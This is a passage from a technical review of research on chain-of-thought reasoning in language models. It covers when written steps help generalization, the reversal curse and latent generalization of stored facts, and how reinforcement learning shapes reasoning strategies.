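Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate what a model gains from written steps from what it loses. They treat a chain of thought as a series of questions that the model answers. To work out 7 × 26, it might ask for 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. They prove that

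risk with steps ≤ oracle-trajectory risk + trajectory-mismatch risk

The oracle-trajectory risk is the average loss on the last question when all the earlier answers are correct. Written steps can help here because a model that has never seen 7 × 26 may have seen many sums like 140 + 42. The trajectory-mismatch risk measures how much the final answer changes when the model relies on its own earlier answers instead of correct ones. For example, if it writes 7 × 2 = 15, it can do every other step correctly and still get 192 instead of 182.

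A direct answer has no mismatch risk, so writing steps makes a model worse when the mismatch lowers accuracy more than the easier last question raises it. This can happen when the model already answers the original question well, or when the procedure makes small errors larger.

Zhang and colleagues describe this magnification with two numbers. A difference between two questions can become up to φ times as large in the model's answers. A difference in the earlier questions and answers can become up to δ times as large in the next question. When φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the mismatch after K questions is at most proportional to

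1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2)

For ten questions, this sum is about 2 if φδ = 0.5, exactly 9 if φδ = 1, and 511 if φδ = 2, so errors can level off, build up steadily or grow exponentially. If the model shrinks differences but the rule for forming the next question magnifies them, the worst-case growth can be exponential even when φδ is below 1. They also prove that without such limits on magnification, a model that is arbitrarily close to correct on every question can still have a very large mismatch risk.

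The theory assumes that the rule for choosing the next question is given. Language models usually have to learn that rule too, and the learned rule may fail in an unfamiliar situation even if the model can answer every question it should have asked.

### The "mirage" experiments

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using a task that looks very similar to Atom-Task. One of its two main operations replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The first turns APPL into NCCY, and the second then turns NCCY into CCYN. The researchers trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

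They tested three kinds of shift, in task, length and format. For the task shift, they trained models on three of the four possible ordered pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth. The models wrote the first step correctly every time, but only 0.01% of their final answers were right. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this is oracle-trajectory risk, because the final answers were wrong even when the intermediate result was correct.

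Zhao and colleagues trained models to replace letters first and move them second, then asked them to do it in the reverse order. The models got every answer right, but none of their written steps were correct. They had written the steps in the trained order, which happens to give the same result. When the researchers used an operation for which order matters, accuracy fell to zero.

In the length tests, models trained only on four-letter strings failed on every string of three or five letters. They added or dropped letters, which kept their reasoning the same length as in training. In the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question, and accuracy fell as they changed more of it. Some of these edits tested more than format, because deleting a letter also gives the model a string of unfamiliar length.

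In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke objects to drawing conclusions about reasoning models from a network of about 600,000 weights. The revised version of the study by Zhao and colleagues partly answers this objection. They fine-tuned two much larger pretrained models on their task, and both got every familiar problem right. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither model reached 1% on problems with one step or three.

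Goedecke also argues that the task requires only a fixed calculation, whereas reasoning models consider alternatives and often change approach when one fails. That objection still holds, but it applies equally to the favourable results on Atom-Task. He also objects that the study does not compare models with people, but this matters more for whether what the models do counts as reasoning than for how far it generalizes.

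The variety of the training data is a plausible reason why Zhao and colleagues' results differ so much from those on Atom-Task. Model size cannot explain the difference, since Qwen3-14B failed where the smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded. With two operations, there are only four ordered pairs, so a model can perform perfectly in training by memorising the ones it sees. Five operations give 125 possible three-step sequences, which makes learning each operation separately more useful. The two studies also used different formats and training procedures, so a direct test would have to vary the number of combinations while keeping everything else fixed.

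Zhao and colleagues found that a model quickly learned previously unseen combinations when they were added as only about 0.015% of the data. They see this as evidence that the model needs examples close to the test problems. The result may also mean that the model had already learned most of the necessary parts and needed only a few examples to combine them.

They also give a theorem, which applies to both direct answers and written steps. It bounds the test risk by the training risk plus 2BΔ plus a term for limited data, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how far the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. When training and test problems do not overlap at all, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss, so it does not determine whether a model will succeed or fail on new combinations. The bound for Atom-Task is more informative because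 it compares the distributions of single steps, which can match even when the whole problems do not.

The main experiments compare how models that write steps perform on familiar and unfamiliar problems. They show that written reasoning can fail after a small change, but they do not show that direct answers would have done better.

### Finding a path across a grid

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, found little general benefit from showing a model worked solutions in its prompt. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, performance improved mainly when the examples closely resembled the test problem. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, show that results in planning can depend heavily on what the reasoning steps contain.

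In their task, FrozenLake, a model must give a series of moves that takes a player across a grid to a treasure without entering a hole. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts text and images, on 1,000 maps from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6. The treasure was at most five rows or columns away from the player. In the hardest test of map size, the maps were up to 10 × 10 and the treasure was at least six rows or columns away.

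The researchers kept the maps and the model the same and tested four formats for the written steps. The first described in words which way to go at each step and why. The second listed the coordinates of the player, the treasure and the holes after each move. The third combined the two. The fourth recorded every stage of A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps lists of the positions it has explored and those it has yet to explore. The table gives results for maps supplied as coordinates.

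| Written steps | Correct, familiar sizes | Correct, larger maps with distant treasure | Average tokens per correct answer on the larger maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 7% | 21 |
| Description | 91% | 9% | 154 |
| Coordinates | 93% | 75% | 474 |
| Coordinates and description | 95% | 83% | 646 |
| A\* record | 98% | 74% | 2,196 |

On familiar map sizes, steps that described the route and steps that listed coordinates performed almost equally well. On the larger maps, route descriptions solved 9% and coordinate lists solved 75%. As on Atom-Task, the steps that helped most kept a record of the current state. Longer text did not guarantee better results, since the A\* records were over three times as long as the combined format but did worse on the larger maps.

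In another test, Neuhaus and colleagues kept every map at 10 × 10 and varied only the distance to the treasure. At the distances used in training, the model that wrote descriptions did worse than the model with no steps, solving 63% of the maps compared with 71%. Neither solved more than 1% when the treasure was farther away. The model that wrote A\* records solved 95% at the training distances and 62% at longer ones.

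Training the model on several solutions to each map also helped. When Neuhaus and colleagues added every shortest path for the same 1,000 maps, the combined format's accuracy at the longer distances rose from 55% to 85%. The larger dataset also meant more training steps, but in a separate check, training several models two or three times as long barely changed their results. The extra paths probably helped by showing the model more than one way to proceed from the same position.

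The gains did not extend to more winding routes. The researchers chose maps where even the shortest path needed moves in all four directions. Such maps had been rare in training. On map sizes used in training, accuracy fell from 98% to 52% with A\* records and from 95% to 14% with the combined format. The A\* algorithm itself would have solved these maps. The model had learned to write text that looked like the algorithm's steps without learning to carry them out reliably.

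Further training on 1,000 maps of this kind raised accuracy with A\* records from 17% to 55% on new, larger maps that needed all four directions. It also maintained or improved the model's average accuracy on the original tests. The same training made the combined format worse on most of those tests, so formats that generalize similarly at first can respond differently to more training.

Fine-tuning on supplied steps can also damage an ability a model already has. Without fine-tuning, a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, solved 78% of the larger maps with distant treasure. After training with the combined format, it solved 50%, although its accuracy on familiar map sizes stayed nearly perfect. After training on A\* records, it solved 83%. A related model with twice as many weights solved 26% without fine-tuning, so an unmodified model is not a dependable alternative.

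### More computation or more supervision

The advantage of written steps on Atom-Task could come from extra information in the training data or extra computation at inference. Each three-step training problem gave the model trained with written steps three correct strings, but gave the other model only the last one.

The number of correct strings in the training data cannot explain the gap. The model that wrote its steps solved 58.7% of seven-step problems after training on a tenth of the three-step problems, which gave it only about 500 correct strings. The direct model learned from about 1,666 final strings and solved 11.0%. A model may still learn more from each intermediate string than from a final one, because an intermediate string shows the effect of a single operation.

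The one-step problems give a better test because they have no intermediate strings, so both models learned the same facts about what each operation does. The model that could write steps at test time solved 91.8% of three-step problems, while the direct model solved 10.93%. Extra information about the operations cannot have caused this difference, but the models had also learned to write different kinds of answers. One had learned a format that names each operation and lists what remains, and the other had learned to stop after a single string. The experiment shows that being able to apply operations one at a time makes a large difference, but the written format that makes this possible also came from training.

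Liang, Yuan and Zhou found a similar effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B solved 64.4% of the problems. Training with written solutions raised this to 79.2%. Training on answers alone reduced it to 19.4%, most likely because it stopped the model from writing out solutions it could already produce. When the researchers deleted or altered a step in half of the training solutions, accuracy was still 75.7%.

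The way a model's intermediate steps are supervised can itself affect generalization. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) compares ways of training models whose intermediate steps are lists of numbers rather than words. With one Llama model, supervising these steps indirectly gave better results than direct supervision on familiar problems but worse results on out-of-distribution problems. A Qwen model showed the reverse. In a separate test that left entire problem structures out of training, the direct method generalized better than an established indirect one in every setting.

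In the grid study, models trained to describe their routes had more supervision and more computation than models with no steps, yet did hardly better on the larger maps, so neither is sufficient for generalizing to them. The multiplication experiments by Bai and colleagues suggest that the advantage of written steps may come from training, since their network learned from written working and then multiplied without it. A full test on Atom-Task would be to train a model on the steps, gradually remove them until it answers directly, and then give it nine-step problems. If it did as well as the model that still wrote its steps, the advantage would have come from training.

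## Drawing new conclusions from facts stored in weights

In the string and grid tasks, the prompt gave the model everything it needed except a method. Many questions also depend on facts that the model learned in training and must recall from its weights. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can often recall such a fact only in the order it learned it. For example, a model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer who B is.

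In "The Reversal Curse", Berglund et al. fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, and some facts put the name first while others put the description first. When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. In the opposite order, it scored 0.1% or less and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Smaller models failed too, even though the training data included other facts in both orders.

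But when the prompt contained the fact in one order and three solved examples, the same models, across every size of GPT-3, reversed it at least 96% of the time.

In-context learning, or learning from text in the prompt, uses inference-time compute to process the text each time someone asks about it. While the text is there, the model can find the description and the name beside it, whichever came first. In-weights learning, or learning by adjusting weights, uses the compute in training, where "A is B" only gives the model practice at predicting B after A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B.

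The obvious remedy is to train in the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both forward and reverse order, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversals than standard models trained with the same compute.

Such remedies seem to add a second fact rather than improve the model's understanding of the first. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two methods that hide words and train a model to restore them. Both methods got nearly every answer right on a simple reversal test, and between 17% and 86% right on two tests with pretrained models. All these scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for. Even in the successful models, the two directions of a fact appeared to be stored separately,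 with no simple link between them.

### The same documents in the prompt and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. One test used real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with the important words replaced by nonsense so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, for example, the model should conclude that gruds are rony.

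On the celebrity facts, the model was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The difference was smaller on the nonsense categories, where the fine-tuned model reversed some facts with better-than-chance accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it used related facts to do this. Someone who has read that "birds include eagles", but not the reverse, might still work out that eagles are birds from the separate fact that eagles have wings. In-context learning barely helped when the documents contained only one fact about a category.

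Latent generalization is the ability to use what the training data imply but do not state. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that models lack this ability because training on one task stores information in a form suited to that task. The model may then fail to recall the information when asked a different question, even if it could answer easily with the original text in its context.

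Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by using more compute in training. They gave a model the documents in its prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This method, which they call augmentation, is a form of amortisation. It often made the fine-tuned model perform better than the one with the documents in its prompt.

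However, someone has to decide in advance which conclusions to write down. Comparing the birth dates of 100,000 people, for instance, involves about five billion pairs. *Latent learning* instead proposes retrieving the original document when a question arises and adding it to the prompt. This worked well in the paper's experiments, but the retrieval system always had access to the relevant documents.

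### Joining two stored facts

A chain of thought can also bring facts into the prompt when the model writes down what it remembers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented married couples. They taught four models that Russ is married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact, and most could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When the models had to answer directly, they did no better than chance, even after training on hundreds of similar questions with direct answers.

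The models could still answer directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also do so when one of the facts was real and came from pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

Models can also struggle to use a single stored fact. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), models trained on invented biographies learned everyone's birth month, but needed 10,000 examples to reach 75% accuracy on whether the month was even or odd, where guessing would give 50%. Models that wrote down the month first did much better. Including written steps in half of the training examples did not improve answers given without them, whereas gradually deleting the steps had worked in Bai and colleagues' multiplication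 experiment.

Part of the reason may be where the network stores new facts. When a model answers directly, it runs through its layers once, so it must find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one that supplies the spouse's birthplace. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on new biomedical and academic facts. The models memorised at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them. Copying the internal representation of the first entity from one layer to another raised accuracy on these questions to between 18% and 54%.

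Those are upper limits, because the researchers used whichever layers worked best. The order in which the layers store the facts cannot be the whole explanation either, since Balesni and colleagues trained the two kinds of fact into successive groups of layers and saw no improvement. Writing out the intermediate answer avoids the problem, because the model then computes the next token starting from the first layer, with the spouse's name already in its context.

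### Augmentation against thinking

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, directly compared thinking at test time with augmenting the training data. They invented two bodies of knowledge, each a hierarchy of seven categories copied 50 times with different made-up names to give 350 categories. They then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could already produce long chains of thought, on 7,140 documents about each body of knowledge.

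To teach the model to think about these facts, they had another Gemini model write examples of good reasoning for ten questions. They instructed this second model to recall facts about the subject, ask itself further questions, and guess and verify when necessary. They trained the first model on the examples, then used RL on 974 prompts to reward correct answers. All the reasoning examples and RL prompts came from the first body of knowledge. The second body appeared only in the fine-tuning documents.

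RL can improve recall on its own, so Chaudhry and colleagues also applied it to two models that answered directly, one trained on the plain documents and one on augmented data. RL considerably improved both. The researchers also tested a model with all of the documents in its prompt. Models had to list every correct answer to a question, such as all the members of a category, and their scores combined the share of their answers that were correct with the share of all correct answers that they found. These scores include answers stated in training, but scoring only the unstated answers led to the same conclusions.

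RL reinforces everything in a successful chain of thought, so it could have trained the model on facts from the second body of knowledge if a chain mentioned them. The researchers prevented this by starting the prompts for each body of knowledge with a different phrase, which kept the model's reasoning to that body of knowledge. They also kept the test questions out of the fine-tuning and RL data.

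The table summarises the results by type of question. A strict reversal is one where no other chain of facts leads to the answer.

| Type of question | First body of knowledge | Second body of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogism | Thinking did much better than augmentation and about as well as having the documents in the prompt | Thinking kept its gains; augmentation gave none |
| Reversal with another route | Thinking did much better than augmentation | Thinking kept its gains; augmentation gave none |
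| Strict reversal | Augmentation did better than thinking | Thinking did better than augmentation but much worse than having the documents in the prompt |

Augmentation probably did better on strict reversals because the process had written the test questions into the training data, not because the model generalized. Its advantage disappeared on the second body of knowledge. Thinking carried over because the model had learned a way to retrieve stored facts that did not depend on any particular category. It could recall that gruds are abmes, then recall facts about abmes, and draw the conclusion from its own text.

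### Guessing a name and checking it

That method does not work for a strict reversal, because no chain of recollections leads from the question to the answer. Suppose a model has learned three facts, always with the name first: Orla Venn built a lighthouse out of glass, Tomas Reke taught swans to carry mail, and Ines Calder mapped the caves of the moon. If asked who mapped the caves, the model cannot get from the caves to Calder, but it can generate the names one at a time and recall what each person did, rejecting Venn and Reke and stopping at Calder. Every step goes from a name to a description, so the model never has to reverse a fact.

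Chaudhry and colleagues saw this behaviour when they tested Gemini on the celebrity facts. In one successful example, the model considered more than 20 other people before it reached the right one. Without thinking, the fine-tuned model was more predictable than with thinking, but only because it was consistently wrong, even with 16 attempts at each question. With thinking, it got some answers right, and more when it had several attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low and well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt.

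The model must first generate the right name as a candidate. The researchers made this easier by training it to produce random names from the list of 120 celebrities. A real question may have thousands of possible answers, and the model might never generate the correct one.

The checks must also be reliable. As an illustration, suppose a model goes through N names in random order, always recognises the right one, and wrongly accepts each of the others with probability f. Its chance of giving the right answer is

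(1 − (1 − f)^N) / (N × f)

With 120 names, the model would answer correctly 58% of the time if f is 1% but only 17% if f is 5%, so a check that works 95% of the time would still leave it wrong on most questions. In the successful example, the model credited the same series of mystery novels to two different people and did not notice. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that false facts in a chain of thought make a false final answer more likely, and that favouring chains without such errors improved accuracy.

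### How new the facts were, and who paid for the compute

The second body of knowledge had different names, and five of its seven categories had a different kind of property, such as an ability instead of an attribute. But its hierarchy had the same depth and number of branches as the first, and the questions required the same kinds of inference. The experiment therefore shows that a learned way of reasoning can carry over to new facts. It did not test a difficulty shift, which would need a deeper hierarchy than RL used, or a kind of inference that RL had never rewarded.

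The second body of knowledge was also a poor test of augmentation, because nobody had augmented it, though a developer with those documents could have done so before training. The result does show that augmenting one set of facts does not teach a model to draw conclusions from another. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues found that training a model on some facts in both orders did not help it reverse others. The first body of knowledge gives a fairer comparison, and there thinking still did better than augmentation on questions that required several facts.

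Chaudhry and colleagues matched the data but not the compute, and did not report total compute for either method. Augmentation requires extra computation before the model goes into use, while thinking requires RL on long chains of thought and then more computation for every question. As with other kinds of amortisation, which method uses less compute overall depends on how often users need the stored conclusions.

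Their comparisons also leave out a model that thinks without the special training, so they cannot separate the effect of the extra tokens from the effect of learning to use them. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, give a reason to think the training matters. They found that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. RL on one set of trivia questions improved results by 9.9% on that set and by 0.6% to 4.2% on four others.

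### Reversals in larger models

Large models have seen many facts in both orders, which hides much of the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models for what remains of it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but often could not recall them when asked an ordinary question.

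Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when a question followed the original order and 74% when it reversed that order. Thinking added about 12 percentage points in the original order and 19 in the reverse, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. More thinking does not help with every factual question, but models specifically trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was at most 20%, so thinking seems mainly to have helped them recall facts they had already stored.

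Reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned the association in both directions and only had trouble recalling it. But the list supplies names that a model would otherwise have to produce itself. The model can recall the facts it stored about each name in the familiar direction and pick the name that fits, so a correct choice does not show that it had stored the reverse association.

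## Reasoning strategies learned by reinforcement learning

In the experiment with invented categories, reinforcement learning (RL) taught a model a way to search its memory that also worked on facts it had not practised with. RL makes rewarded behaviour more likely. To train a reasoning model this way, a program gives the model a problem, collects a batch of attempts and checks only the final answers. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

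During reinforcement learning, the model develops its own strategies for using inference-time compute, such as working backwards or guessing and checking, without being told how to reach the answer. These strategies are stored in its weights, so a model can have plenty of inference-time compute for an unfamiliar problem and still use it badly.

### Working backwards from the output

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, built a task that makes the model's strategy visible. The model sees the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and must find several inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, with the last digit wrapping round to the first. The model can work out from the code that a two-digit input gives 22 if its digits differ by 2, so 20, 31 and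 42 all work. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative is enumeration, in which the model guesses a whole string, works out what the function does to it, and guesses again if the result is wrong.

The researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 18 functions, and held out 6 similar functions for testing. The training problems had outputs of 4 to 6 digits and asked for two inputs. On problems of the same size that used the held-out functions, the model scored about 90% and used derivation in 85% of its answers.

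Four harder tests also used functions that were absent from training. The first required three to six inputs, and accuracy stayed above 80%. The second used outputs of 6 to 10 digits, and the third combined both changes. In the fourth, the functions made the string one digit longer or shorter, which no training function did, and accuracy fell to 6%. The model used derivation less than half the time on each of the last three tests. Most failures were long series of guesses that continued until the model ran out of tokens.

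Pang and Wang call this strategy collapse. The model used the right method on familiar problems, so it did not fail simply because it lacked the ability. Its successful answers came from valid reasoning, so the failure did not come from cheating in training either.

A simple classifier could predict the strategy from the model's internal signals before the model had written any analysis, even among problems with the same function and test type. Pang and Wang suggest that the model may start with a strategy already selected. But the model had already read the whole problem by then, so it could also have chosen the strategy in response to the particular output.

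### Why one-to-one functions helped

All the training functions were many-to-one, so several inputs could give the same output. Pang and Wang trained another copy of the model on an equal mix of these and one-to-one functions, which have a single correct input for each output. For example, one function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. To find the input that gives 4723, the model can subtract 1 from each digit and reverse the result, which gives 2163.

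These extra problems were less like the test, which always asked for several inputs. The new model did about as well as the old one on familiar problems, but on the functions that changed the string's length it was more accurate (25.2% versus 6.0%) and used derivation more often (92% of the time versus 48%). Over three training runs, average accuracy was 21.7% with the one-to-one functions and 5.3% without them. Adding more many-to-one functions instead did not help, so greater variety alone cannot explain the improvement.

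Pang and Wang explain the benefit by how much information each step of reasoning gains. Finding a correct answer requires

D = log₂(number of possible answers / number of correct answers)

bits of information. In the earlier example, 16 of the 100 two-digit strings produce 22, so D is about 2.6 bits and a random guess succeeds about one time in six. With a one-to-one function, D is about 6.6 bits and a guess succeeds one time in 100. Ten-digit strings would raise D to about 33 bits. Working out one digit gains about 3.3 bits, so ten such steps are enough, whereas rejecting one guess leaves almost ten billion strings to try.

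They also proved that a reward for the final answer can favour the more informative steps. Let p be the probability that the model will eventually succeed from its current position. In the simplest version of RL that they analyse, the credit for writing a token is

credit = p after the token − p before the token

If writing a useful equation raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, its credit is 0.4. The method used in the experiment gives every token in an attempt the same score, but averaged over many attempts, it changes the weights in the same direction as per-step credit would. One-to-one functions make lucky guesses rarer, which widens the gap in credit between derivation and guessing.

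The theory covers which strategies training reinforces, but it does not prove that a reinforced strategy will persist on a new kind of problem. Two further experiments support the idea that it will. In one, Pang and Wang cut the limit on response length during training from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, which left less room for guessing. In the other, they restricted which digits could appear in the answers. Both changes increased the use of derivation on the harder tests, but neither matched the accuracy of the equal mix when the string changed length.

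The model trained on the mix still got most of those answers wrong, so choosing the right strategy was only part of the problem. If guessing never worked and derivation succeeded equally often for both models, the original model would have scored about 13%, twice its actual score. The one-to-one functions therefore probably made the model better at derivation as well as more likely to attempt it. However, with three one-to-one problems for every many-to-one problem, the model used derivation even more but made more mistakes in carrying it out, and its overall accuracy was lower.

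Pang and Wang chose a base model on which strategy collapse would be visible. They excluded a Llama model because it reached only 27.1% on familiar problems after RL, which was too low for a useful test. They also excluded a newer four-billion-parameter Qwen model as too strong, because it reached 97.8% after only 20 training updates. It is therefore unknown how often stronger models suffer strategy collapse.

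### Easy examples as a route to hard ones

The choice of training problems also determines whether RL can discover a useful strategy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model receives the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The model writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward if that is the correct end.

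Following the links forward is the quickest solution, but not the only one. A model that mostly steps backwards, and only occasionally forwards, can also earn almost the full reward if it stays on the right chain and takes long enough. The researchers proved that RL nevertheless leads a simplified one-layer transformer to step forwards, provided that a fraction c of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. The training time needed to make each step correct with probability at least 1 − ε grows no faster than

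n² / (c × ε²)

The trained model then works from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in training.

Without such easy problems, learning can take exponentially long. Early in training, the model sometimes jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries no information about its earlier steps. If each step has a one-in-five chance of a jump, a model that starts 3 steps from the end avoids jumping about half the time, but one that starts 50 steps away does so only about once in 70,000 attempts. The researchers proved that if every training problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes unless the training time is exponential in n.

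The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for stepping forwards, and that training changes only some of its weights. To test the idea on a real language model, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations in which variables depend on one another, and tested it at difficulty level 15. Training only on level 15 gave 52.9% accuracy, while training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. Training on levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though the model had seen no level-15 problems in training.

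Training only on very simple problems failed to produce good results on hard ones. The theorem does allow learning from easy problems alone, but only because its simplified model treats every point in the chain the same way.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested RL on a wider range of mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators to separate three kinds of generalization. For each test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems.

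| Kind | Example of training | Example of test | Effect of RL on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided polygon | Clear gains on slightly harder problems, with little or no gain on some much harder ones |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Little or no gain in most cases |
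| Transformative | Count five-letter words by going through cases | Count words of length n, which needs a different method | Almost no gain, with accuracy often at 0% |

In the exploratory tests, RL raised accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 points on moderately harder ones, according to Dziri's (2025) summary of *OMEGA*. At the harder level, accuracy rose by 53 points on logic puzzles but only 8 on geometry. Training on levels 1 to 4 of greatest common divisor problems left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%, so including easy problems in training does not guarantee success on harder ones.

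The transformative tests show how training on one method can interfere with using another. In the word-counting example, the task is to count n-letter words when three letters are each available n − 1 times. Counting case by case becomes unmanageable as n grows, but it is easy to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use the same letter n times. On matrix-rank problems, RL raised accuracy by 56 points where the familiar method worked. Where the problem required another method, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, so RL had damaged an ability the model already had.

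Sun and colleagues also found a pattern resembling strategy collapse in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. In its wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, the share of tokens used for calculation fell from about 65% on the easiest problems to below 40% on the hardest, and the model guessed at the result more often. Its calculations became more reliable as the problems got harder, so arithmetic errors alone cannot explain the failures.

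Later results on combining skills are more encouraging. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. When supervised training had included some two-part chains, RL greatly improved the model's performance on chains of three to five parts. When supervised training had included only the separate parts, RL on the same chains brought no improvement. The paper notes that the lack of improvement conflicts with an earlier study in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

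*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. A four-billion-parameter model scored 69.39%, compared with 40.27% after RL without the two-part problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks can also improve single skills, whereas training on single skills may not prepare a model for combined tasks. These results are consistent with *OMEGA*, which trained only on separate skills and excluded test problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other.

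How well RL generalizes also depends on how skills are combined. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The RL-trained models generalized to larger sets of numbers and to arrangements of operations absent from training. However, they remained weak on expressions with most of the operations in the right operand, such as 50 − (6 × (3 + 4)), even compared with other expressions of the same depth.

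### Transfer between subjects

Soon after the first reasoning models appeared, Nathan Lambert predicted in *Why reasoning models will generalize*, on the Interconnects site, that their training would generalize well beyond mathematics and code. He argued that RL teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, which is useful in almost any subject. He expected ample evidence by the end of 2025. He did not expect reasoning models to be best at everything, and he thought they would often cost more for the same performance.

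*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their pre-RL versions. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the subjects used for training and lowered it by 3.19 points in others, but results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a related 14-billion-parameter model gained about 25 on code and 24 elsewhere.

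Because the 18 models had different training, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics also improved coding, but training on either mathematics or code made the model worse at questions about law, finance and medicine. The third copy, trained on questions that rely on general knowledge, improved at mathematics but got worse at general-knowledge questions. The researchers attribute this loss to how little these questions have in common, even within the same broad area.

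Performance outside the trained subject did not always fall. A Llama model trained on mathematics improved by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere. In all three versions of the experiment that trained on mathematics, though, the model did much better in mathematics than elsewhere.

Some narrower skills have transferred well. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on ordinary school problems. Accuracy was 83% before training, 82% after the model learned to imitate examples, and 88% after RL. Training on Pang and Wang's string problems also helped with mathematics. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on many-to-one functions alone, and 39.8% after training on the mix. Some of these tests are small, however, and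 one problem on a 30-question competition paper changes that test's score by 3.3 points.

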